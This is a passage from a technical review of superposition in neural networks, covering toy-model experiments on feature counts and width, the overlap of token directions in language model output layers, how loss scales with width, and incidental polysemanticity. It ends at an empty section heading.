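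At first sight the bound allows an enormous number of features. If k stays fixed, n can grow exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison for the toy model, where each feature fires with a fixed probability p. Adding features then also adds active ones, since k is about pn. Putting k = pn into the bound gives a width of order

n × p log(1/p)

For a given p, the number of features is therefore at most proportional to m. This agrees with their experiments, in which doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, as long as many features remained unlearned.

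The difference is large. The table gives k ln(n/k) for a layer with 10,000 features and for three versions of a layer with a million, leaving out the constant factor:

| Features | Active at once | Firing probability | Dimensions needed | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 265 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% | 495 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 3,800 | 260 |
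| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 26,500 | 38 |

Representing a hundred times as many features takes less than twice the width if 50 are still active at once, but a hundred times the width if each feature fires as often as before. Doubling the width from 265 to 530 raises the maximum number of features from 10,000 to two million if the number active at once stays at 50, but only to 20,000 if each feature's firing rate stays the same.

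The constant factor changes the absolute numbers but not the comparisons between rows. With the crude readout above, every width is eight times larger, so the first layer needs about 2,100 dimensions instead of 265. The constant matters far more when calculating how many features fit into a given width with a fixed number active, because it then appears in an exponent. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an example in which a layer has to detect when several features are present together. Changing only the bias can reduce the number of features the layer tolerates to its fourth root, which would turn a million into about 32. Exact feature counts derived from this kind of bound are therefore not very reliable.

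*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives a feature count to find how narrow a network can be and still hold the features of a wider one. It uses 1/(p ln(1/p)) as the number of features per dimension, where p is the probability that a feature fires. For Pythia-410M, p is about 0.8%, which gives about 27 features per dimension, or some 28,000 in a layer of width 1,024. This calculation sets the unknown constant to 1. The formula also works only for rare features. The paper states that the formula gives one feature per dimension when every feature is always active, but it divides by zero in that case.

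Real feature sets probably lie between the extremes in the table. Guo and colleagues found that when features have unequal frequencies, the toy model tends to represent the common ones first, so the features a wider network adds are rarer than those it already had. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank, a hundredfold increase in features makes about ten times as many active at once, as in the third row. A steeper fall in frequency brings the result closer to the second row, and a flatter one brings it closer to the fourth. In every case, a layer may need more room if it must compute with its features as well as store them.

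Elhage and colleagues saw the linear limit as good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, but noted that the limit still lets superposition increase dramatically as features become rarer. They listed the real frequency and importance curves of features as an open question, and suggested estimating them by training models of several sizes and comparing the models' losses and how often their neurons fire.

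## More width for a fixed set of features in toy models

The argument that wider networks should be less entangled has three premises:

- The set of useful features stays the same.
- The layer gets wider.
- Training uses the extra dimensions to move feature directions apart.

If all three hold, interference shrinks with every increase in width. The experimenter controls the features and the width of a toy model, so the premise to test is the one about training, which is not obviously true. Training reduces the error in the network's output and does not directly reward small overlap. A wider layer can reduce the error by separating the directions it already has, or by giving directions to features that a narrower layer dropped, which can leave the layer as crowded as before.

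### Two regimes set by weight decay

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied these two uses of width separately. They trained the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues at six widths from 10 to 100, with 1,000 features and an average of one active feature per input. The i-th most common feature fired with probability proportional to 1/i^α. They varied α from 0, where all features are equally common, to 2, where the most common feature is a million times as common as the thousandth.

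Liu and colleagues set the degree of superposition with weight decay. Under ordinary weight decay, a feature keeps its length only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. They also used negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's length towards 1. With strong ordinary decay, the number of features longer than one half was close to the width, so there was little superposition. With weak or negative decay, nearly all 1,000 features had directions at every width.

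When superposition is weak, the represented features hardly overlap, so a wider network has nothing to disentangle. The extra dimensions go to features that a narrower network dropped, and almost all of the loss comes from the features that are still missing:

loss ≈ (4/3) × (total firing probability of the dropped features)

The factor 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature's strength, which is again uniform between 0 and 2. The benefit of extra width therefore depends on how common the remaining features are. If the network represents exactly as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most common, the dropped features account for these shares of all feature activity:

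| α | Width 10 | Width 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 61% | 31% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.5% |

For α above 1, the theory predicts that loss falls as a power of width with exponent α − 1. The measured exponents were close to this in the runs with the least superposition. Runs with very strong weight decay departed from the prediction because the decay removed features that the network still had room for.

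When superposition is strong, every feature already has a direction, so extra width can only move those directions further apart. The mean overlap fell in proportion to 1/m at every α. When the frequencies were fairly even, the loss also fell about in proportion to 1/m. This is expected because a single active feature adds an error to the reading of each other feature. The error is proportional to the cosine between the two features' directions, and the loss squares it. For random directions, the typical cosine is about 0.32 at width 10 and 0.10 at width 100.

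Larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, gave similar results. Liu and colleagues tried feature frequencies that fell with rank exponentially, as a power law, or linearly. Under strong superposition, the loss exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, respectively. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss.

With strong superposition and very uneven frequencies, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent near 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues offer a conjectural explanation. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m(m + 1)/2 directions that all make the same angle with one another. In the trained networks, roughly the m²/2 most common features had lengths above 1 and small, nearly equal overlaps. If these features contribute negligible error, the loss comes from the features ranked below them, whose total firing probability falls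 as m grows, with exponent 2(α − 1).

This explanation is probably too simple. At width 45 the well-separated group would already include all 1,000 features, leaving none to produce the faster fall. Liu and colleagues trained more networks, with widths from 50 to 150, and the exponent still rose when α was above 1.5, though less than the formula predicts. They suggest that overlap increases gradually from common features to rare ones, instead of jumping at a particular rank.

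Weight decay largely determined whether extra width went to new features or to separating old ones. These experiments therefore show the effect of each use of width, but not which would result from training without weight decay.

### Training without weight decay

Guo and colleagues used no weight decay in the experiment described earlier, which had 10,000 equally common features and an average of 50 active. Every feature started with a random direction of length 1, so if a feature has no direction at the end, training removed the one it had rather than failing to learn one.

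In narrow networks, the lengths split into two clusters, one near zero and one of order 1, even though the features were statistically identical. As the width increased, fewer features fell into the cluster near zero, until none did. Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the smallest width at which only one cluster remains. By width 350, the network represented all 10,000 features.

The loss changed in step with the lengths. Below the critical width it fell slowly, because most of it came from features the network dropped, and a moderate increase in width still left many of them out. Above the critical width it fell as about 1/m, as in the strongly superposed networks of Liu and colleagues. So the premise about training is mostly wrong for narrow networks, where extra width mainly lets the network represent more features, but it becomes right once there are no more features to add.

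Even then, training only partly explains why the directions separate. Guo and colleagues ran a control that kept the directions at their random starting values and trained only two numbers, a length and a bias shared by all features. The loss followed the same trend with width. The mean overlap of random directions also falls as 1/m, so adding dimensions moves them apart even when training doesn't arrange them.

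Training matters more as the width approaches the feature count. In another control, all the directions had the same length but could turn freely, and training brought their mean overlap down to the Welch bound. Training also made large positive errors from interference rarer than large negative ones, which helps because the ReLU removes negative readings.

### Where the critical width comes from

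We can estimate the critical width by comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from representing it. Each feature is active with probability p = E/n. When a feature is active, its strength has a mean of 1, a variance of 1/3 and a mean square of 4/3.

If the network drops the feature, the best it can do is output a constant close to zero. The expected squared error is then about

(4/3)p

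which doesn't depend on the width.

If the network represents the feature, its reading contains interference. When the network represents all n features and n is much larger than m, the variance of the interference is about σ² = (4/3)E/m. The feature is inactive on most inputs, and the output should then be zero, so the network needs a negative bias that hides most of the interference. Call this bias −βσ. If interference follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds the bias falls roughly as e^(−β²/2). The best bias makes this chance comparable to p, so that false readings on the many inactive inputs do about as much harm as the bias does on the few active ones. This gives

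β² ≈ 2 ln(1/p) = 2 ln(n/E)

The bias also makes the true readings too low by βσ. The network can partly compensate by lengthening the feature's direction, but this raises strong readings more than weak ones and so cannot correct both. With strengths between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared error remains. Ignoring smaller terms, the cost of representing the feature is

p × β²σ²/4 ≈ (2/3)p × (E/m) ln(n/E)

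The two costs are equal at a width of half E ln(n/E). However, a newly represented feature also interferes with the readings of all the others. Counting this harm doubles the cost of adding the last feature, which gives

critical width ≈ E ln(n/E)

The firing probability p multiplies both the loss from dropping a feature and the loss from representing it, so it cancels. A rare feature adds little loss either way, because representing it does most of its harm when it fires. Rarity therefore affects the critical width only through the logarithm, and the number of features active at once matters much more. The result has the same form as the compressed sensing bound, but that bound describes when every feature can be recovered, while this one describes when representing them all is worthwhile.

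For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives 265, which is the same order of magnitude as the observed width, since the network represented every feature by width 350. Guo and colleagues also varied the number of active features, and the critical widths were about equal after they divided each by E ln(n/E).

The formula's constant factor is less reliable. When strengths vary more around the same mean, the formula predicts a larger critical width, but in the experiments the critical width shrank. Guo and colleagues correctly predicted this decrease when they minimised the approximate loss numerically instead of using the simplified formula.

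The formula gives a critical width of about 7 for the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used 1,000 features with about one active at a time. This figure is rough because the formula assumes many active features. Even their narrowest network was wider than this, at 10 dimensions, which fits their finding that nearly all features had directions unless weight decay removed them.

The papers differ on how loss depends on the number of active features. Guo and colleagues found that, above the critical width, loss grows roughly with the square of E, because more active features mean both more readings to get right and more interference in each. Liu and colleagues found that it grows roughly in proportion to E, but they tested averages of only 1 to 7.5 active features, at a width of 63. The critical width is about 37 at the upper end of that range, so their networks may have been too close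 to the transition, and had too few active features, for quadratic growth to appear.

### Features per dimension rise, then fall

The number of features per dimension, r/m, peaks near the critical width. Once all 10,000 features have directions, r cannot grow, so r/m falls as width increases, from 29 at width 350 to 10 at width 1,000 and 2 at width 5,000.

Below the critical width, the network represents more features as it gets wider. At a fixed firing probability, interference depends on r/m, so doubling both the width and the number of represented features leaves each reading about as noisy as before. The r/m at which adding another feature stops being worthwhile should therefore be the same at every width. The number of represented features would then grow in proportion to width, keeping r/m constant, until all the features were represented.

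The simplified formula of Guo and colleagues predicts this, with about 38 features per dimension in their setting. In the trained networks, r/m instead rose towards its peak. They note that the prediction holds only when ln(n/E) is very large, which experiments cannot achieve. Random variation in the number of active features may also contribute to the rise. If a network represents 1,000 of these features, an input typically activates 5 of them, give or take 2. If it represents all 10,000, an input typically activates 50, give or take 7, which is a much smaller relative variation. Inputs with unusually many active features are especially noisy, so a narrow network may have to represent fewer features per dimension.

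The measures of entanglement therefore give different answers, depending on the width:

| | Below the critical width | Above it, but far below n | Close to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented features | Increase with width | All n | All n |
| Features per dimension | Rise | Fall as 1/m | Approach 1 |
| Mean overlap | Falls as about 1/m | Falls as about 1/m | Falls faster, towards 0 |
| Typical interference | Stays level or rises | Falls as about 1/√m | Falls faster, towards 0 |

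Below the critical width, smaller overlaps do not make any single feature easier to read, because additional active features offset them.

### Uneven frequencies and correlated features

The critical width increased when Guo and colleagues made firing probabilities fall as a power of rank while keeping the average number of active features fixed.

The calculation above suggests why. For a model to represent every feature, even the rarest one must be worth representing. Common features interfere with the rarest feature's reading on almost every input, but that feature almost never fires, so it needs a larger bias relative to the noise. The larger bias removes more of its true reading when it does fire. Common features also take more than an equal share of the dimensions, which leaves less room for the rare ones.

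Uneven frequencies nevertheless reduced the loss, because the network was more accurate on the features that occur most often. Guo and colleagues calculated how each feature's length, bias and share of the dimensions should change in response to small differences in frequency. In trained networks, the changes were in the predicted directions but smaller than predicted.

The transition is clear only when feature frequencies are not too uneven. Up to an exponent of about 1, the lengths in narrow networks form two groups. At an exponent of 2, they decline smoothly from common features to rare ones, so no gap separates represented features from dropped ones and the critical width is no longer well defined. Word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent of about 1, as Liu and colleagues note, so real features may lie near the edge of the range where the theory applies.

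Correlation between features can also move the transition. Guo and colleagues made the number of active features vary more from input to input than it would if features fired independently, while keeping the features interchangeable. This raised the critical width because inputs with many active features produce the most interference. Increasing the correlation cannot raise the critical width indefinitely, because a single dimension would be enough to recover all the features if they always fired together with the same strength.

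These tests do not include pairs of related features, such as "December" and "Christmas", whose overlap can be useful. With such features, extra width might separate some directions but leave useful overlaps in place.

### Why superposition lasts until the width reaches the feature count

The network stops dropping features at the critical width, but superposition continues beyond it. With 10,000 features and 50 active, about 350 dimensions are enough to represent every feature, but giving each one its own dimension takes 10,000.

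Guo and colleagues show why a network trained only to reduce its error would not stop sharing directions between features before its width reaches n. A layer of width m can represent m features in perpendicular directions and drop the rest. Giving one dropped feature the direction opposite to a represented feature recreates the earlier case of two features sharing a single number. With strengths between 0 and 2, this change reduces the error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.005, representing the extra feature removes about 200 times as much error as the added interference creates. The same argument works at any width below n, including n − 1. An opposed pair may not be the best arrangement, but it proves that an arrangement with no superposition is never optimal at these widths for independent features this rare.

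This argument can still apply to a rare feature. If the two features fire with different probabilities, halving the new one's probability roughly halves both the saving and the cost. But its partner must usually be inactive. If the two often fire together, the cost can exceed the saving, and the network would need a different partner or arrangement.

Superposition can still become unimportant well before it disappears. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 evenly spread features, interference at width 8,000 was 0.04, while active features had an average strength of 1. Whether such a layer counts as disentangled depends on how accurately one needs to read its features.

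Strong weight decay can remove superposition at a much smaller width, as it did in some of Liu and colleagues' networks, but only by making the network drop most of its features. The claim that superposition lasts until the width reaches the feature count therefore applies only to networks trained on the error alone, without weight decay.

### What has been proved

The evidence for the transition itself comes from experiments and approximations. Liu and colleagues say they could not solve for the best directions under strong superposition. Guo and colleagues assume that features fall into two uniform groups and that interference follows a bell curve. Two mathematical studies support parts of this account more firmly.

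*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analysed large toy models with equally common features. As the number of features increased to 8,192, the trained networks treated them more and more alike. Each feature's output responded to its own input with nearly the same strength, the biases were nearly equal, and the distribution of the interference approached a bell curve. If this symmetry is exact, the loss depends on only three numbers: the strength of a feature's response to its own input, the bias and the size of the interference.

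Cowsik and colleagues then derived a lower limit on the interference, closely related to the Welch bound, and constructed an artificial set of weights that reaches it and matches the loss of trained networks. The team also found that replacing the ReLU with any other function that treats each reading separately could improve the loss by at most a constant factor, so it would not change how the loss falls with width.

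Cowsik and colleagues observed the symmetry in trained networks but did not prove it. It rules out dropping some features while keeping others. They saw it strengthen with size across the widths and firing probabilities they tested, whereas Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks with 10,000 features break it. Size alone should not remove the disagreement, because at a fixed firing probability p, the predicted critical width is a fixed fraction, p ln(1/p), of the feature count. Cowsik and colleagues let the network learn separate tables for storing and reading features, while Guo and colleagues used the same table for both. It is unclear whether this difference explains the different results.

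*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which a layer of width m, followed by a bias and a ReLU, can identify exactly which features are active. It assumes that features are either on or off and that their directions are already well spread. If the features fire at random, identification succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features, E, is at most of order m/log n. A width of order E log n is therefore enough, which is close to the critical width of Guo and colleagues. If identification has to work for every possible combination of active features, the guarantee covers only about √m active features, even for the best-spread directions.

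These theorems show that a wide enough layer can hold all the features in readable form, but not that training finds such a layer or that it drops features when the layer is narrower. Guo and colleagues point out that training nevertheless starts to drop features below about the width that a single step of bias and ReLU needs to separate them all, and that the two thresholds have the same form.

These results are limited to models in which every feature is a direction and the network only has to reproduce its input, and most of the experiments use independent features. Language models also train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct next token. Liu and colleagues give an approximate argument that cross-entropy also depends on squared overlaps when these are small, but Guo and colleagues leave open whether their transition occurs with other losses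 and architectures.

Both groups also generated new inputs at every training step, so their networks never ran short of data. A rare feature may appear only a few times in a language model's training data, so the model could fail to learn it even if the layer is wide enough to represent it.

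## Token directions in language models of increasing width

Nobody can set the number of features in a trained language model, but a developer can keep the list of tokens the same while making the model wider. The output layer has one direction for each token, so it comes close to the toy setting, and researchers can check whether the token directions move apart as width grows.

### One direction per token

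A language model's last hidden layer produces a list of m numbers, h, from which the model predicts the next token. The output layer, also called the language model head, is a table W with one row of m numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token i is Wᵢ · h, which measures how far h points along row i. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

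This resembles the reading half of the toy model, since each row reads one item off a shared list of numbers. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, but a typical width is a few thousand at most, so the rows have to overlap. When two rows overlap, an h that raises the score of one token also changes the score of the other.

Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature, which they call a naive mapping. With this mapping, they know the number of features and can read their directions from the weights without a sparse autoencoder. They measured how often tokens occur, using a million tokens for each combination of four tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and four text collections. Frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent close to 1. In their toy models with strong superposition, when feature frequencies fell this slowly with rank, loss fell roughly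 as 1/m, where m is the model's width.

The comparison is only fair if the vocabulary is the same at every size. Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They used one tokenizer per family, which implies that the tokens don't change with size within a family. The tokenizers differ between families, so only comparisons within a family keep the features fixed. Liu and colleagues don't list the number of rows in each model's output table, which can vary slightly because developers often pad the table with unused rows.

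### Overlap falls, as it would for random directions

The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the smallest Pythia) to 72 billion (the largest Qwen2.5). For each model, Liu and colleagues rescaled every row of the output table to length 1 and computed the cosine between every pair of rows. The mean overlap was roughly 1/m across the four families. Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to the noisy measurements, so the overlap itself has no measured exponent.

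They also found that no row had zero length, and concluded that all these models represent their entire vocabulary and are in strong superposition. This is not very surprising, because the architecture gives every token a row, and a token with a row of zeros would get the same score in every context, so training strongly favors nonzero rows. Training does not put the same pressure on a middle layer to represent any particular concept.

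The 1/m trend also says little about training, since random directions follow it too. The table compares random directions with the Welch bound for a vocabulary of 50,000:

| Width | Tokens per dimension | Mean overlap, random directions | Smallest possible mean overlap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 | 0.00098 | 0.00096 | 2% |
| 2,048 | 24 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 4% |
| 4,096 | 12 | 0.00024 | 0.00022 | 8% |
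| 8,192 | 6 | 0.00012 | 0.00010 | 16% |

At width 1,024, perfect training could lower the mean overlap by only 2% compared with random directions, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. Unused rows alone could mask it. If 400 of 50,000 rows were unused and all pointed the same way, they would add 0.000064 to the mean overlap, a quarter of its total value at width 4,096.

A fixed set of token directions becomes less entangled on average in wider models, but a model with random rows would show the same trend. The trend can still matter, since extra width also lowered the loss in the toy experiments with frozen random directions.

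Departures from 1/m would be better evidence of what training does. Liu and colleagues point out that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training should pull their directions together. Like the overlap between "December" and "Christmas", this overlap may persist in a wider model. A better test would compare the whole distribution of overlaps in a trained output layer with the distribution for random rows. Liu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their toy models. The overlaps among the strongly represented features usually varied less than overlaps among random directions would, which is evidence of learned arrangement that the mean alone cannot provide.

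### From overlap to cross-entropy

The toy model's squared error obviously depends on squared cosines. The link to cross-entropy takes a few steps, and Liu and colleagues derive it for an idealised case. Suppose the correct next token is i, and h has length 1 and points exactly along row i, so any remaining loss comes from the output layer alone. To simplify, let every row have the same length s, and write cⱼ for the cosine between row i and row j. The correct token then scores s, every other token scores s·cⱼ, and the loss is

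loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(s·cⱼ − s))

where the sum runs over all the incorrect tokens. If s·cⱼ is small, e^(s·cⱼ) is about 1 + s·cⱼ + (s·cⱼ)²/2. If the whole sum is also small, the logarithm is about equal to the sum, which gives

loss ≈ e^(−s) × [(n − 1) + s Σ cⱼ + (s²/2) Σ cⱼ²]

The number of incorrect tokens, n − 1, doesn't depend on width. The plain cosines would cancel if they were as often positive as negative, but in language pairs like "cats" and "dogs" leave a small positive remainder, which Liu and colleagues treat as a property of the data. The only remaining terms are the squared cosines, which are the overlaps, so the part of the loss that depends on width should fall as 1/m.

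The same formula gives the size of the effect. With 50,000 tokens, s has to be above about 11 for the sum to be small. If s is 12 and the mean overlap is 1/m, overlap adds about 0.02 to the loss at width 1,024 and about 0.005 at width 4,096. These numbers depend heavily on s, but one could measure the lengths in a real model and compare the predicted loss with the fitted loss, which would be a stricter test than matching an exponent.

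Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Real text usually has more than one plausible continuation, so h should not point exactly at one token, and the earlier layers also make errors. The derivation also assumes that s stays the same as models get wider. Liu and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of language limits how large s can be, and they found that the average row length hardly changed with model size. But a token's score also depends on the length of h, which the derivation fixes at 1. If h were longer in wider models, interference in the scores would shrink more slowly than the overlaps do.

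### The width exponent

To see how loss actually changes with width, Liu and colleagues ran the models on 10,000 text segments from each of four collections and fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant

The fit used the same C and the same exponent a for every model, with a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text collection. The constants are needed because some text is harder to predict, and no width would bring the loss to zero. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on width, compared with 50% if that loss were exactly proportional to 1/m.

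A second estimate comes from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and training data. Parameter count in these models grows as width to the power 2.52, and an earlier analysis found that loss falls with parameter count with an exponent of 0.35. Multiplying the two exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06 for the exponent relating loss to width. Both estimates are near 1, but each falls below 1 by about twice its stated uncertainty.

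These exponents are evidence against one simple alternative, in which a narrow model represents only the most common tokens and ignores the rest. With 50,000 tokens whose frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the ignored tokens would make up 34% of text at width 1,024 and 22% at width 4,096. Quadrupling the width would then cut the width-dependent loss by just over a third, whereas an exponent of 0.91 implies a cut of about 72%.

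But wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so an exponent fitted to width alone includes some of the benefit of depth. A model's parameter count is roughly 12m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers, so if parameters grow as m^2.52, ℓ must grow as about m^0.52. In a talk on the same work, Liu and colleagues gave separate exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth, without error margins.

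Separating the effects of width and depth could explain why the combined exponent is a little below 1. If two thirds of the loss falls as 1/m with width and one third falls as 1/ℓ with depth, the combined loss falls with an exponent of about (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.52), or 0.84, because depth grows only as m^0.52. By this rough calculation, a measured exponent of 0.88 is compatible with a true width exponent of 1.

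The Pythia family avoids the problem in a few pairs of models, such as the 410M and 1.4B, which differ in width but not in depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make use of this variation by fitting

loss = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ measures how much training the model has had, taking the learning rate into account, and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. They evaluated the eight Pythia models at 13 points during training and estimated the loss that each would reach if training continued indefinitely. They then fitted the width and depth terms to those estimates for the six largest models.

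The fit was good, but it had three adjustable numbers for six models, and Liu and Gore had fixed the exponents of width and depth at 1. The data are therefore consistent with 1/m, but the fit does not establish that the exponent is 1. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia evidence is less conclusive for width and depth than for training time, because the family covers a limited range of sizes. The Chinchilla models cover more shapes and also fit the formula, once Liu and Gore exclude those with too little training. A third family, Farseer, cannot be used to separate the two terms, because its developers kept width and depth in exact proportion.

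*Neural Scaling Universality* therefore provides further evidence that part of the loss falls roughly as 1/m. It does not measure overlap, so it provides no direct evidence on whether overlap is the cause.

### Does superposition explain the scaling law?

Mechanisms other than overlapping directions can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues discuss a theory in which many neurons do the same job with independent errors, so averaging their outputs gives an error that falls as 1/m. Such a network has more neurons than it needs, which is the opposite of superposition. Liu and Gore themselves explain the 1/ℓ term by averaging, with different layers making independent errors on similar work.

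Dropped features could also produce a loss that falls as about 1/m, if the features are not tokens. When a toy model drops its rarest features, the loss exponent is α − 1, where α describes how fast feature frequency falls with rank. Tokens have α near 1, which is why the argument above excludes dropped tokens. Nobody knows α for the concepts in the middle of a language model. If it were near 2, the exponent would be near 1, and dropping the rarest concepts would give the same 1/m loss.

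Shi and colleagues are similarly cautious in their survey. They note that the analysis covers the output layer but does not measure intermediate layers. They think the results support a particular interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes loss fall with size across the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when an experimenter alters the width or the feature statistics.

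Liu and Gore expect changes in the data to alter the coefficient c_m but leave the exponent at 1, and they propose measuring the coefficients under controlled changes to data and architecture. If someone trained models on text with a more uneven vocabulary and the measured overlaps correctly predicted the new c_m, that result would be hard to explain by averaging.

Researchers also dispute whether the exponents depend on the data at all. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive an exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens in a text fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched their results from training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two text collections.

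This exponent describes how loss falls with the amount of training data. It conflicts with the broader claim that generic mechanisms fix all the exponents, but not directly with the 1/m law, which concerns width. Liu and Gore reply that language statistics predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which fit early training, whereas later training has an exponent closer to 1/3. They suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage, which is plausible but doesn't settle which stage matters most for any given model.

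*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* looks at the whole network instead of one layer. It measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, and how far the responses to different inputs share the same directions. It combines the two into a single number, F. In the toy model, F depends partly on the overlaps between feature directions, which connects it to superposition.

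The experiment covered 152 combinations of depth and width, in twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. In the five budgets of 10 million or more, combinations with lower F had lower loss, and the correlation was at least 0.95. The relationship disappeared in some of the small budgets, where the correlation was −0.19 at 1 million parameters and −0.06 at 1.6 million.

This is only an association, and F depends on both overlap and the overall strength of the model's responses. A low F also doesn't necessarily mean that features are well separated. In one of the paper's toy experiments, F fell late in the sweep, as the training set grew, yet the network still did slightly worse than always outputting the training average. The results are compatible with the overlap explanation but don't test it.

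The preferred shapes are harder to reconcile with Liu and Gore. If loss has the form c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ, the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every size, and both should grow as the cube root of the parameter count. Across the 152 shapes, the preferred depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46, and the preferred width to the power of only 0.27. These models are tiny by current standards and the training recipe was unusual in several ways, so the formula may still hold for larger models. Liu and Gore also found that the loss changes little over a wide range of shapes near the optimum, which makes the best ratio hard to locate.

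These small models can also help test whether tokens are the right features to count. If they are, Liu and colleagues expect the loss due to limited width to disappear once the width reaches the vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own dimension. They also say that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language, in which case the loss would keep falling beyond that width. Testing this with an ordinary language model would require a width of 50,000 or more. The models in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* process text one byte at a time, so their vocabulary has only 256 entries.

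The best shape at 50 million parameters had 40 layers, which implies a width of about 320 by the usual formula. This estimate is rough because the proportions inside each layer varied between shapes, but it suggests that training benefited from having more dimensions than tokens, even though the extra width meant fewer layers. Token overlap cannot explain that part of the benefit. It could come from giving features inside the network more room, or from the additional computation a wider layer can do.

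## Whether neurons become more specialised as models grow

A wider model has more neurons as well as more dimensions. In a transformer, researchers usually study the neurons in the feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Pythia-1.0B has a width of 2,048 and 8,192 of these neurons per layer, and Pythia-6.9B doubles both. If the features stayed the same, there would be more neurons per feature, so each neuron could respond to fewer unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave this as one reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret, but found no such improvement in the image models they tested.

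### Features that share a neuron by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call the chance sharing mentioned earlier incidental polysemanticity. It can happen even when there are neurons to spare. A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens in a variant of the toy model. This variant has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and exactly one active feature per input. Training also penalises the sum of the absolute activations (an L1 penalty), which pushes each feature to use few neurons.

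When feature i is on, the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ), so the network reproduces its input perfectly if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product. This holds if each feature has its own neuron, and also if two features share a neuron with weights of +1 and −1. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, so their losses are equal.

The random starting weights therefore decide which one training finds. If we ignore interference between features, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at a rate proportional to

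(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty pushes them all down equally. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) grow and weights below it shrink. As the feature's length approaches 1 this threshold rises, so more weights disappear until only one neuron is left. It is usually the neuron on which the feature had its largest starting weight.

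For any two features, the chance that they have their largest starting weight on the same neuron is 1/m, where m is now the number of neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of pairs that start on the same neuron is

n(n − 1)/2m ≈ n²/2m

If 1,000 features are each assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features are expected to share a neuron. The number is surprisingly high for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

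About half of these pairs separate during training. If both weights have the same sign, each feature raises the other's output, and training pushes one or both weights to zero. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the features stay together. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/4m, or 25 in the example. The researchers tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 shared neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest. The measured count fell in proportion to 1/m, and they found the factor of 1/4 fairly accurate.

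Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number shared between features. A network with 1,000 features would need more than 250,000 neurons for the expected number of shared neurons to fall below one. Extra width is therefore a poor way to eliminate incidental polysemanticity, whereas one neuron per feature is enough to make superposition unnecessary.

However, the fraction of neurons that are shared falls faster than the number of shared neurons. The fraction is about n²/(4m²), so doubling the number of neurons divides it by four. In the example, only 0.25% of the neurons are shared. This decrease depends on the number of features staying fixed. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the fraction stays the same. With one feature per neuron, it is about a quarter.

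A reader of the preliminary report objected that the features in this experiment never fire together. The reader argued that if they sometimes did, opposed features would cancel and separating them would lower the loss, so there would be far less sharing, perhaps none. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that the effect would be worth measuring. The objection is reasonable, but training may not find the better arrangement even if it exists. To move to an unused neuron, a feature would have to grow a new weight from zero while the L1 penalty pushed that weight back down.

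Few developers train modern networks with an L1 penalty on activations, but noise can have the same effect. Shi and colleagues say the mechanism also appears in trained models. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way.

### More neurons for a known set of features

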